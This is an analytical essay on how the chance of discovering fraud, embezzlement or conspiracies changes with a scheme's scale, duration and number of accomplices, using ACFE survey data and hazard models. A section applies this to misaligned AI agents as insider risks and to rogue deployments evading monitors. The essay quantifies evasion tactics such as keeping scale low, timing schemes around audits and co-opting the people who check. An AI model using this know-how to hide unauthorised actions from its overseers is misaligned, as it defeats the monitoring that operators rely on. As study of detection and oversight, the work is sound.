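# How the odds of discovery grow with the size of hidden wrongdoing, and what that implies for AI agents

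## What does it mean for the odds of discovery to grow with size?

Embezzlement, accounting fraud, insider trading and Ponzi schemes (in which the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money) last only as long as they stay hidden, and many grow in the meantime. Economists and fraud examiners have long studied how such schemes come to light. A narrower question is how the chance of discovery changes as a scheme grows. It plausibly rises, as most people would guess, and whether a wrongdoer gains by expanding the scheme depends on how much it rises.

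Suppose a bookkeeper steals $10,000 a month from an employer for two years. The bookkeeper could instead take $20,000 a month, continue for four years, or bring in enough colleagues and suppliers to double the number of people involved. Each change doubles the scheme in some sense, but we have no reason to expect all three to raise the odds of discovery by the same amount.

### Scale, duration and touchpoints

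Scale here means how much a scheme does per unit of time, such as dollars per month. Duration is how long it has been running. A touchpoint is any person, record or system that the scheme must deal with and that could expose it. Total losses, the figure newspapers usually print, combine all three.

The difference shows up in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 workplace frauds they had investigated. Besides loss and duration, ACFE calculates "velocity", the loss per month, which is equivalent to scale. Expense-claim frauds ran for a median of 18 months at about $1,900 a month. Cheque and payment tampering ran for only 13 months but took $8,800 a month, so it did roughly three times the damage. The dimensions also tend to increase together. Frauds with three or more perpetrators took $27,000 a month, against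 $4,600 for a lone perpetrator, so the two groups differ in both scale and touchpoints.

### Warning, recognition, action

"Discovery" is a loose word too. A scheme first gives off a warning sign, then somebody has to recognise the sign as wrongdoing, and then somebody has to act. The steps can lie far apart. In ACFE's cases 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, yet the typical fraud lasted a year. (Investigators recorded those flags with hindsight, and presumably plenty of honest employees show them as well.)

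Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, built this separation into a model of corporate accounting fraud. Auditors and financial analysts examine a company from time to time and produce a reassuring or suspicious signal. Board members or regulators then decide whether to intervene, and because intervening is costly, they do so only after a suspicious signal. The data fit the model reasonably well. Across 928 cases of misreporting between 1982 and 2012, misconduct was more likely to end just after the company issued audited accounts. Earlier research had credited auditors with directly exposing only about a tenth of frauds, so they seem to matter mostly because their reports prompt other people to act.

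Sometimes nobody acts effectively on a warning. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concluded that proper follow-up from June 1992 onwards could have uncovered the fraud well before Madoff confessed in December 2008. The response lag is the time between the first usable warning and effective action, and in this case one could put it at sixteen years.

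The arithmetic below assumes that a scheme ends as soon as it is discovered. If it continues after discovery, the extra loss is its scale multiplied by the delay. For example, a three-month delay in stopping a $40,000-a-month scheme costs $120,000. This extra loss grows in proportion to scale, however good the detection was.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

For a hidden scheme, the hazard rate, a term from reliability engineering, is the chance that someone discovers it in the next month, given that nobody has yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which describes this instant and may differ in the next. Suppose that 1,000 schemes are running and investigators find 50 of them in the first month. The hazard rate for that month is 5%. If they find another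 50 in the second month, the rate rises to 5.3%, because only 950 schemes were still hidden when the month began.

The survival curve shows the share of schemes still undiscovered after each length of time. In this example, that share is 95% after one month and 90% after two.

In the simplest case, the hazard stays constant at h. The formulas in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same handbook, then give exp(−ht) for the share still hidden at time t, 1/h for the mean time to discovery, and about 0.693/h for the median. At 5% a month, the mean is 20 months and the median just under 14. The mean is higher because a few schemes last a very long time. The share still hidden after a year is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%. (The exponential formula gives 55% because it spreads the risk evenly through each month instead of applying it once a month.) About 30% are still hidden after two years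 and 5% after five.

If a scheme has a constant 5% chance of being discovered each month, the chance that someone has found it rises from about 45% after one year to about 70% after two. The monthly chance, or hazard, stays the same, so a scheme that has survived three years is no more likely to be found next month than one that began yesterday. Whether the hazard itself changes with age is harder to say. It could rise as false entries pile up in the books, or fall as the thief gets better at making them. Many machines have a bathtub-shaped hazard curve, which starts high, falls to a long flat stretch, and rises as parts wear out. NIST notes that a series of constant monthly hazards can approximate a curve of any shape, so the simple formula is less restrictive than it looks.

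If each touchpoint is an independent risk, the scheme's overall survival curve is the product of the curves for each touchpoint. For small risks, this is roughly the same as adding the hazards. Ten people who each have a 0.5% chance of exposing a scheme in a given month together have about a 5% chance, and twenty have nearly a 10% chance. Real touchpoints are seldom independent. In the model of Black and colleagues, another observer adds less to the odds of detection the more closely that observer's signals match those of the existing observers. If all twenty people rely on the same forged ledger, the second ten may add almost nothing to the odds.

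### When growth pays

Suppose that a scheme of scale s has a hazard of a·s^β. The number a is the hazard at one unit of scale, and it reflects everything else about the situation, such as how careful the wrongdoer is and how good the auditors are. The scaling exponent β determines how fast the hazard rises with scale. Doubling the scale multiplies the hazard by 2^β, so the hazard stays the same when β is 0, rises by about 41% when β is 0.5, doubles when β is 1 and quadruples when β is 2.

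When the hazard is constant, the mean time to discovery is 1 divided by the hazard, or 1/(a·s^β) months. The scheme takes s each month, so the expected total taken before discovery is s/(a·s^β), or s^(1−β)/a.

To put numbers on it, let one unit of scale be $10,000 a month and let a be 5%. At that scale the bookkeeper lasts 20 months on average and takes $200,000, whatever β is. Now the bookkeeper moves up to $40,000 a month:

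| β | Hazard per month | Mean time to discovery | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20 months | $800,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10 months | $400,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 months | $200,000 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 2.5 months | $100,000 |

In the row for 0.5, the larger scheme is discovered in half the time, but the employer still loses twice as much. An auditor might reasonably take the faster discovery as proof that the controls work. Whenever β is between 0 and 1, larger schemes end sooner but still do more damage.

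When the exponent is exactly 1, the thief's pace doesn't change the expected total, because each stolen dollar carries the same risk. The chance of staying hidden is exp(−a·s·t), which depends only on s·t, the amount taken so far. When the exponent is above 1, each dollar is riskier if the thief takes it as part of a larger monthly sum, so a thief who takes less each month can expect to steal more in total before being discovered.

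Some wrongdoers need a particular amount and don't care about averages. Reaching a total T at scale s takes T/s months, and the chance of getting there undiscovered is exp(−a·T·s^(β−1)). If the bookkeeper wants $400,000, taking $10,000 a month requires 40 months and succeeds about 14% of the time. Taking $40,000 a month requires only ten months, and the chance of success is 37% if β is 0.5, still 14% if β is 1, and 2% if β is 1.5.

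*Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) presents a similar early model, in which a criminal who offends faster tends to be caught sooner. Income from crime is therefore discounted at a rate that depends on the pace of offending. Davis also included fines, which the formula above leaves out, and concluded that a higher probability of detection deters more than a comparable increase in punishment, whatever the criminal's attitude to risk.

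A single β is only a rough description, partly because the hazard also depends on what surrounds the scheme. *Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) models an insider trader who can hide among ordinary traders but whose hazard rate always rises with the size of the trade. The insider does best with a trade larger than the average trader's but smaller than the whole crowd's combined. In the terms used here, a bigger crowd lowers the parameter *a*.

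A scheme's size also changes over time, partly because it has gone undetected so far. In the model in *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2022), a manager does not know how good the monitor is. Each period without detection lowers the manager's opinion of the monitor, and the fraud grows steeply. A long-running fraud may therefore be large because it lasted, even if the data seem at first to show that it lasted despite its size.

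The biggest difficulty, to my mind's eye of any statistician, is that a differs from one wrongdoer to the next.

Black and colleagues' model implies that the managers with the most to gain put the most effort into concealment. In their data, misstatements that affected more areas of the accounts had a lower hazard of discovery. They interpret this as a sign of effort, since careful people can run wide frauds, which is more plausible than the idea that touching more accounts protects a fraud. Comparing big schemes with small ones therefore mixes β with differences in skill, and does not show what would happen to a given scheme if it grew. The comparison also covers only the schemes that somebody found.

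### Why human cases matter for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or company accounts. It is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend and would not accept. A monitor is a person or program that reviews the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of misconduct. The three kinds of size also apply to agents. Scale is the number of unauthorised actions per day, duration means the same as before, and touchpoints are the systems, logs and people that the agent has to deal with.

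*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, urges the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as it treats human insiders. Both have authorised access, can misuse it, and may try to conceal the misuse. The memorandum calls the two risks "functionally indistinguishable", which seems fair as a point about access. But similar access does not imply that an agent's hazard rate rises with scale as an embezzler's does, and the memorandum offers no evidence on that.

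There is little direct evidence on large schemes, though it would be better than analogy. Apollo Research draws mainly on behaviour in research settings, along with occasional anomalies in real use, and warns that models may act differently once deployed. The closest thing to a survey of the large-scale risk is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public information or leave the exercise silently,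 which limits what outsiders can learn.

Estimating a hazard rate requires data on many schemes with known start and end dates. The SEC enforcement records that Black and colleagues used include both dates for hundreds of accounting frauds, and ACFE's survey covers the durations and losses of a broad range of workplace schemes. Nobody has yet assembled a comparable record for AI agents.

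## Does each extra month make a workplace fraud likelier to be found?

The longer a fraud runs, the more likely it is to be discovered eventually, even if the monthly chance of finding a still-hidden fraud stays constant. Testing whether that chance is higher in the fortieth month than in the fourth requires data on how long many frauds lasted. ACFE probably has the largest collection.

### Which frauds get into the survey

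Between July and September 2025, ACFE ran an online survey asking certified fraud examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. The investigation had to be over, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. The examiners had worked on the cases themselves, but they presumably had to reconstruct when each fraud began.

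The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. The mean cost was $1.457 million, fourteen times the median, even after ACFE capped the most extreme 2.5% of losses at each end. A quarter of the frauds cost about $22,000 or less, and a fifth cost a million dollars or more.

Losses grow with time, so asking examiners for their largest case probably skews the sample towards longer frauds. Some 59% of the respondents had investigated more than five frauds in the previous two years, and 29% had investigated more than twenty, so many of them reported one large case and left out several smaller ones. The sample also partly reflects which organisations hire examiners, as the previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), acknowledged. Frauds that nobody found are missing. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*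 examines the same problem in research on price-fixing.

### From durations to a monthly hazard

Actuaries use a life table to work out how the risk of death changes with age. They divide the deaths at each age by the number of people who reached that age. The same method works for frauds, with discovery in place of death. ACFE's duration chart gives the share of frauds that ended in each of eight time bands, and the shares add up to 100%.

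In the first six months, 33% of the frauds came to light, and another 23% did in the next six. Because only 67% were still hidden at the start of that second period, the chance of discovery during it was 23 out of 67, or 34%, and the chance of staying hidden was 66%. A monthly survival rate of 93.2% gives 66% over six months, so the monthly hazard is 6.8%. The other rows use the same calculation.

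| Months since the fraud began | Share of all frauds found | Still hidden when the band began | Chance of discovery within the band | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 6.5% |
| 7–12 | 23% | 67% | 34% | 6.8% |
| 13–18 | 9% | 44% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 19–24 | 13% | 35% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 25–36 | 9% | 22% | 41% | 4.3% |
| 37–48 | 4% | 13% | 31% | 3.0% |
| 49–60 | 4% | 9% | 44% | 4.8% |
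| Over 60 | 5% | 5% | – | – |

The hazard appears to halve after the first year and then double. This is more likely to come from examiners rounding to whole years than from anything in the workplace. An examiner who remembers a fraud as lasting "about two years" enters 24 months, which puts the case in the 19–24 month band.

ACFE's median supports that suspicion. The median is exactly 12 months, so at most half of the frauds ended within 11 months. Since 56% ended within 12, at least 6% of all the frauds must have a recorded length of exactly 12 months. If the frauds in months 7 to 12 were spread evenly, less than 4% of the total would fall in month 12. The 2024 edition has the same dip and rebound, with 9% of frauds in months 13–18 and 14% in months 19–24.

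The monthly hazard is more reliable when calculated over whole years. It was 6.6% in the first year, 5.6% in the second, 4.3% in the third, 3.0% in the fourth and 4.8% in the fifth. The differences among the last three years are weak evidence. Only 4% of the sample, fewer than a hundred frauds, was found in the fourth year, and because ACFE rounds to whole percentages, the true hazard for that year could be anywhere between 2.5% and 3.7%. The combined figure for years three to five is 4.0%. The same calculation on the 2024 edition gives 5.9% for the first year, 5.1% for the second and 4.0% for the next three, so the pattern does not depend on one batch of cases.

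On these figures, a fraud that is still hidden is no more likely to be discovered in a given month than in the month before. If the chance of discovery had stayed at its first-year level, only 1.6% of the frauds would have lasted more than five years, but 5% of those in the survey did.

The survey probably understates the decline, because examiners who report only their largest case leave out many short, small frauds. Including those would make the first-year hazard even higher. The calculation also assumes that frauds start at a fairly steady rate. The cases ended within about two years of one another but began at very different times, so a wave of fraud during the pandemic, for example, would raise the number of cases at one particular age.

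### Why older frauds might be safer

A fraud that has run for three years seems, if anything, less likely to be discovered in the next month than a new one, but that doesn't mean the thief became safer by continuing.

Employers may catch careless thieves first. Suppose that half of all thieves are careless and run a constant 10% risk of being caught each month, while the other half are careful and run a constant 4% risk. The average risk starts at 7%. After two years, only about one in six of the remaining thieves is careless, and the average has dropped to 5%. This invented population would have 45% of its frauds still hidden after one year, 23% after two, 13% after three and 4% after five, close to ACFE's figures of 44%, 22%, 13% and 5%.

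Seniority sorts the real cases in the same way. Frauds by ordinary employees ran for a median of 8 months, those by managers for 14, and those by owners and executives for 23. (The 2024 edition had 8, 18 and 24.) If the chance of discovering an ongoing fraud is the same every month within each group, the 2026 medians imply monthly chances of about 8.3%, 4.8% and 3.0%.

Employees and managers each accounted for 41% of the cases, and owners and executives for 16%. Combining the three groups in those proportions gives an average hazard of 5.7% in the first year and 4.4% in years three to five, even though each person's risk stays the same. Owners and executives would be about a sixth of the thieves at the start and more than half of those still undetected after five years. Rank alone could therefore explain roughly half of the fall in the life table. Differences in care, luck and workplace could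 plausibly explain the rest.

Some thieves may also get better at concealment with practice. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment, and in 39% the culprit had created false paper documents. Someone who has already got twenty false invoices past the accounts department knows which details the clerks check. This is a reasonable guess, though, because ACFE did not measure whether concealment improved during a fraud.

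The victim may instead get used to the fraud. An accounts department that compares this year's spending with last year's will query a sudden jump in the cleaning bill. A year later, it will judge the next bill against the inflated one. The survey contains a little evidence for this. Where employers rotated jobs or made staff take holidays, the median fraud lasted 8 months, compared with 12 elsewhere. Refusing to take holidays was also among the warning signs associated with the longest frauds. A stand-in who has never seen the cleaning bill may well ask about it. But some frauds need the thief's daily attention, and these would collapse during a holiday even if nobody had got used to them.

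These explanations imply different risks for a bookkeeper whose fraud has gone undetected for three years. If employers simply catch careless people first, this bookkeeper faces the same risk as on the first day. If the bookkeeper has learned to hide the fraud better, or the employer has stopped noticing, the risk has fallen. Data on how long frauds last can't distinguish these cases on their own, because a group of people who each face a different but constant risk can produce the same pattern as people whose individual risk falls over time.

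### Accounting fraud points the other way

Black and colleagues found that the hazard rises with age in corporate accounting fraud, the opposite of ACFE's trend. A fraud in its third year was more likely to end in the coming quarter than one in its first. They studied 191 cases from the SEC's enforcement records, which together covered 1,439 financial quarters, an average of 7.5 quarters per fraud. Dividing 191 endings by 1,439 quarters gives an average hazard of about 13% a quarter, or 4.6% a month, which is not far from ACFE's.

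Part of the reason may be that false entries have to be replaced. Managers often inflate profits through accruals, which are entries for income or costs that the company records before any cash moves. Accruals later reverse, so a manager has to make new false entries to sustain the fraud, and auditors and analysts have more and more statements to compare. The simplest version of Black and colleagues' model has a constant hazard, but the hazard grows if inconsistencies become easier to spot as false statements accumulate.

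The risk of discovery also rises at the financial year-end, when the audit takes place. For an otherwise typical fraud in its sixth quarter, the estimated hazard was 11.7% in an ordinary quarter and 17.2% at year-end. The year-end hazard was 38.4% if the auditor had added explanatory wording to the report. Such wording usually looks innocuous, like a note about a change in accounting standards.

Managers seem to time their frauds around the audit. Some 57% of the frauds began in the first quarter of the financial year, as long as possible before an audit, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Those frauds had a much lower hazard of discovery later on, and by the sixth quarter the difference was almost 20 percentage points. Black and colleagues treat the early start as a sign of planning, which would mean that some schemes are better hidden from the beginning and don't have to improve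 over time.

Their result contradicts the ACFE survey less than it seems to. They recorded when the false statements stopped, which can happen before anyone notices them. More importantly, they adjusted for lasting, unobserved differences between companies. The raw life table from ACFE's survey has no such adjustment, so the early removal of careless thieves lowers its hazard. Each fraud could be growing likelier to be discovered even as the average chance of discovery falls among the frauds still hidden.

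Nobody seems to have made the same correction for ordinary thefts of cash or stock. I expect the answer to depend on whether the scheme leaves records that have to stay consistent with each other. A false balance sheet has to agree with the one before it, which isn't true of padded expense claims. A fraud that becomes likelier to be found each month can still last a long time. Financial statement fraud had the longest median duration of any type in ACFE's survey, at 24 months, and theft of cash on hand had the shortest, at 9.

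### Longer frauds cost more

Losses rise steeply with duration in ACFE's data. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months, $100,000 for those that ended in months 7 to 12, $250,000 for those that ended in the third year and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

Losses would rise with duration even if the chance of discovery stayed the same every month, because the loss is whatever the thief had taken by the time somebody noticed. The pattern therefore doesn't show that long frauds become more conspicuous. If a bookkeeper steals $10,000 a month and has a 5% chance of being discovered in each month the theft continues, the loss is $30,000 if the employer finds out after three months and $600,000 if it takes five years.

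Dividing each band's median loss by the midpoint of the band gives a rough monthly loss. This is between about $8,000 and $11,000 for every band up to four years, then rises to about $15,000 for frauds that ended in the fifth year. Most of the increase in losses over the first four years therefore comes from thieves taking money for more months at much the same pace.

That steady pace suggests that the scaling exponent β is small, at least when one compares different thieves. If the hazard rose in proportion to scale, a thief who took $20,000 a month would run four times the risk of one who took $5,000. With monthly hazards of 10% and 2.5%, only 8% of the fast thieves would still be hidden after two years, against 54% of the slow ones. The longest frauds would then be mostly slow ones, and the amount stolen per month should fall as duration increases instead of holding steady.

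That conclusion is risky because a thief's rank also affects the odds of detection. ACFE puts the typical loss at $6,300 a month for employees and $20,700 for owners and executives, yet the executives' frauds lasted almost three times as long. Fitting the model to those two groups alone gives a β of about −0.9, which would mean that stealing faster makes a thief harder to catch. That estimate isn't a reliable guide to a clerk's risk, because executives can often override controls that would stop a clerk. ACFE's respondents blamed an override for about a fifth of executive frauds. In the model, executives have a lower *a*, the hazard at one unit of scale. That difference could easily mask a positive β that applies to every individual thief.

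### Does surveillance find frauds faster?

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method accounted for more than about 5%. ACFE also reports that the median duration was 6 months for frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring, 7 for automated transaction monitoring, 8 for account reconciliation, 12 for tips and 24 for notification from the police.

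ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive methods, such as a police notification or a confession, which need no effort from the employer. The 6-month and 24-month figures also appear in the 2024 edition. But the duration of the frauds a method exposes is a poor measure of how quickly the method works.

One detection method can be four times as effective as another even when the thefts they expose have lasted equally long on average. Suppose that each month, a company's cameras have a 4% chance of exposing a given theft and the police have a 1% chance. The combined chance is about 5% a month, so thefts last about 20 months on average. Cameras make four in five of the discoveries among new and old thefts alike, so the thefts they expose have lasted as long, on average, as those the police expose.

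A gap between 6 and 24 months must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that the police become more important as a fraud ages, perhaps because outside complaints take time to reach them. Another is that cameras and police detect different kinds of fraud. A camera over a till may catch a cashier stealing, but it won't record a director's arrangement with a supplier. The losses fit this second explanation. The median was $66,000 for frauds exposed by surveillance, while for police cases it was $890,000 in ACFE's chart and $500,000 in its statistical table. The table contains only 34 surveillance cases and 32 police cases, too few for fine comparisons.

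Employers that watch their staff closely also differ from other employers in many ways. For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, ACFE compared organisations that had the control with organisations that didn't. The median fraud lasted 8 months in organisations with surprise audits and 16 months in those without. For regular analysis of the organisation's data, the figures were 9 and 16 months. These differences are large, and both controls could plausibly cause them.

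But organisations with a code of conduct also found frauds sooner, after 12 months instead of 18. The difference was the same for organisations with an internal audit department, even though a code of conduct doesn't inspect anything. A code is probably a marker of a well-run organisation, which will tend to have auditors and attentive managers as well. Employer size also complicates the comparison, since 52% of organisations with at least 100 employees carried out surprise audits, against 16% of smaller ones. Surprise audits may well shorten frauds, but we can't use the survey to separate their effect from that of everything else such employers do. An employer with many branches could test the effect by choosing at random which of them to audit without warning.

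## Do more accomplices and contacts make discovery likelier?

An embezzler who recruits a colleague, or starts billing through five suppliers instead of one, adds points where the fraud could be exposed, even if the monthly take stays the same. Three workplace thieves aren't discovered about three times as fast as one, though they would be if every such point carried an equal and independent risk. One reason is that the risks are unequal, because thieves choose their accomplices but usually can't choose who else sees the invoices.

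### A leak model for large secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on the risk that somebody talks. The aim was to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would need the silence of a great many people. In the model, each of N conspirators has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in a given year, deliberately or by accident, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent for the year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

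φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses φ as the yearly hazard. If the number of conspirators stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−φt). In the model, a single leak ends the conspiracy, and outsiders never discover it on their own.

The estimates of p come from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory in 1998. Grimes assumes that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, which lasted six years, that requires a hazard of about 11.6% a year. Dividing this by 30,000 people gives roughly 4 in a million per person per year.

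| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to favor the conspirators. Even so, no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

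### The correction, and a ceiling that remains

The original paper made a mistake about conspiracies that shrink. The chance that a secret has already come out can't fall over time, but the paper's formula allowed it to, because it multiplied the current hazard by the whole time elapsed, as if the group had always been its present size. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40 who had taken part in a single secret event, the formula gave a chance of exposure that peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell as they died.

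Grimes's *Correction* (2016), which followed five weeks later, adds up the hazard year by year:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The curve now flattens as conspirators die but never falls. The results for groups of constant size, including the moon-landing figure, stayed the same.

Even after the correction, Grimes's model mistakenly uses φ, the probability of at least one leak in a year, as a hazard rate. That probability can't exceed 1 however many people take part, but a hazard rate can. For example, a secret that lasts a month on average has a rate of 12 a year. As a result, every conspiracy in the model has at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year, even one with ten million members, and takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is why a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 conspirators lasts nearly as long in Grimes's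 results as the moon hoax, 3.2 years against 3.7.

The ceiling depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same formula with weeks instead of years and calculated that a plot among 886,640 drug-company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. With years as the unit, the formula would have given just over three years for the same people and underlying leak rate.

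If each person leaks independently with probability p a year, the chance that all N people stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(N·t). The hazard is then −N·ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly N × p for small p. It rises in proportion to the number of people and has no ceiling. For PRISM this gives 12.3% a year instead of 11.6%, a slight difference, but the difference is large for hundreds of thousands of conspirators.

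### Who counts as a conspirator, and what counts as a leak

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that newspapers and other academics have relied too heavily on Grimes's numbers. All three secrets in the sample came out, so it is biased towards detected cases, and nobody knows how many similar secrets are still hidden. Grimes had acknowledged that this might make p too high, but thought that other cautious assumptions more than made up for it.

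Grimes's main cautious assumption was to count whole workforces. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 in the Tuskegee case are the Public Health Service's present-day officers. Most of them presumably knew nothing. Counting too many people lowers the estimated risk per person, which makes secrets look easier to keep. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about the bad forensics, the risk would be about 4 in 1,000 per person a year, 18 times Grimes's figure.

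But Grimes multiplied the rate by NASA's whole workforce, and Hagen suspects that a few hundred people could have run a moon hoax. For 300 people, Grimes's lowest rate gives about a 6% chance of exposure over fifty years and his highest gives 97%, so these estimates don't establish whether a hoax of that size would probably have been exposed.

In a 2021 paper, Grimes replies that a scientific fraud could not stay within a small circle, because other scientists would check the results. This is reasonable for claims that outsiders can test. But Grimes also concedes a good deal, because the outsiders' checks would then expose the fraud, and the model leaves those checks out.

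Hagen also disputes Grimes's start date for Tuskegee. Grimes counts from 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it, but Hagen counts from 1932 because the doctors deceived the men from the beginning. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the uncertainty about who knew.

The most damaging objection is that in each case somebody talked well before the date of exposure, without effect. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with NSA surveillance. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden did. Snowden's documents made the story much harder to dismiss. Buxtun tried several times before succeeding, and a group of Black professionals sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, which did nothing with it. Whitehurst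 wrote to superiors for years. People therefore leak more often than Grimes estimated, but one leak is often not enough to expose the wrongdoing.

None of the three successful whistleblowers, Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, had taken part in the wrongdoing, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith. They worked in or for the institutions concerned and came across what others were doing. Grimes modelled conspirators who reveal their own secret, but he fitted the model to cases in which people outside the conspiracy revealed it.

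Hagen accepts the model's claim that a larger conspiracy is more exposed than a smaller one, all else being equal. But p depends heavily on who knows what, how practised they are at secrecy, and whether they have proof. The model also assumes that each person's decision to talk is independent of the others', which is doubtful because colleagues who share a loyalty may all keep quiet for the same reason, as might copies of a single AI model.

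### Three thieves last as long as one

Workplace fraud is a better test, because there are far more cases and investigators usually know who took part. About half of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey had more than one perpetrator. If the hazard were N × p, with the same p for everyone, frauds by pairs would last half as long as frauds by individuals.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month | Implied p per person per year |
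|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 | 0.69 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 | 0.35 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 | 0.23 or less |

The last column comes from the constant-hazard formula. A median of one year implies a hazard of 0.693 a year, which is 0.23 per person when divided among three people. The rate per person would be lower for larger groups. The three rates would be equal if each thief added the same risk, but they differ. If every thief had the lone thief's rate of 0.69, a three-person fraud would have a median duration of four months.

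Examiners often round durations to whole years, which could hide a modest difference between lone thieves and groups but not plausibly a threefold one. The survey also focuses on each examiner's largest case, so it probably leaves out more short frauds by individuals, who steal slowly, than by groups, who steal faster. Adding the missing cases would tend to make lone thieves look easier to catch than groups, which makes the result even more surprising.

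The rate of 0.23 is also far above Grimes's estimates, at about 940 times the FBI figure and 56,000 times the PRISM figure. If three embezzlers leaked at the FBI rate and could be caught only through a leak, they would keep their secret for a median of 940 years.

Most of the roughly thousandfold gap between the rates for embezzlers' accomplices and government employees arises because the 0.23 figure divides every discovery among the perpetrators. It includes discoveries that auditors, managers and customers made without anyone in the scheme talking, so it isn't really a leak rate. Confessions uncovered only 16 of the 1,044 frauds in ACFE's statistical table of detection methods. Tips uncovered 43% of all the frauds in the survey, but a tipster need not be an accomplice. Even if accomplices had supplied every tip, which is most unlikely, leaks would account for only about 0.1 of the 0.23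 discoveries per person per year.

Theft leaves a discrepancy that somebody can notice, such as a bank balance that is too low, missing stock, or a payment for goods that never arrived. An accountant can find it without knowing that there is a secret. The people whose data PRISM collected still had their data, so they had no loss to investigate.

### What an accomplice is worth

Groups of three or more steal almost six times as fast as lone thieves and go undetected for just as long. Taken at face value, this means the scaling exponent β is about zero, or negative if each accomplice also adds some risk.

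A likelier explanation is that accomplices remove some risks as well as adding others. Many employers separate duties, so that the person who enters an invoice can't also approve it. Suppose a clerk working alone faces a 5% chance of discovery each month, of which 3 percentage points come from the colleague who approves payments. If the colleague joins the scheme, those 3 points disappear. The colleague might talk, which adds perhaps half a point, so the pair's monthly chance of discovery is 2.5%. If β is 1, doubling the monthly take would bring it back to 5%.

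This invented pair steals twice as fast as the clerk did alone and goes undiscovered for just as long, much like the pairs in ACFE's survey. But the pair's hazard still rises in proportion to scale. In the model, the accomplice has lowered *a*, as seniority does for executives, and the pair has used the extra safety to steal more. The flat durations are therefore compatible with a β of either zero or one.

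ACFE similarly suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls together. In its survey, 48% of accomplices were fellow employees, 29% were suppliers and 11% were customers. Median losses were higher with an outside accomplice than with a colleague. A supplier who might otherwise have exposed a false invoice will tell an auditor it is genuine if they share the proceeds.

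A further reason for caution is that groups and lone perpetrators tend to commit different kinds of fraud. More than half of the corruption cases had several perpetrators, which is unsurprising because a bribe needs someone to pay it and someone to take it. Bribery also leaves less of a trace in the victim's books than a forged cheque does, so a lone forger who takes on a partner does not then face the average group's odds of discovery.

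Recruiting an accomplice also means sharing the money. Two thieves who take $10,400 a month get $5,200 each, only $600 more than the lone thief's $4,600. The first thief has little reason to share unless the second person provides access to much more money or disables an important check.

### Bystanders with something to say

The people around a fraud have not agreed to keep it secret. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's survey, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Another 14% were anonymous, and competitors, banks and shareholders provided a few. ACFE did not count accomplices separately, so some of the employees may have been accomplices who changed their minds, but customers and competitors would have had their own reasons to complain.

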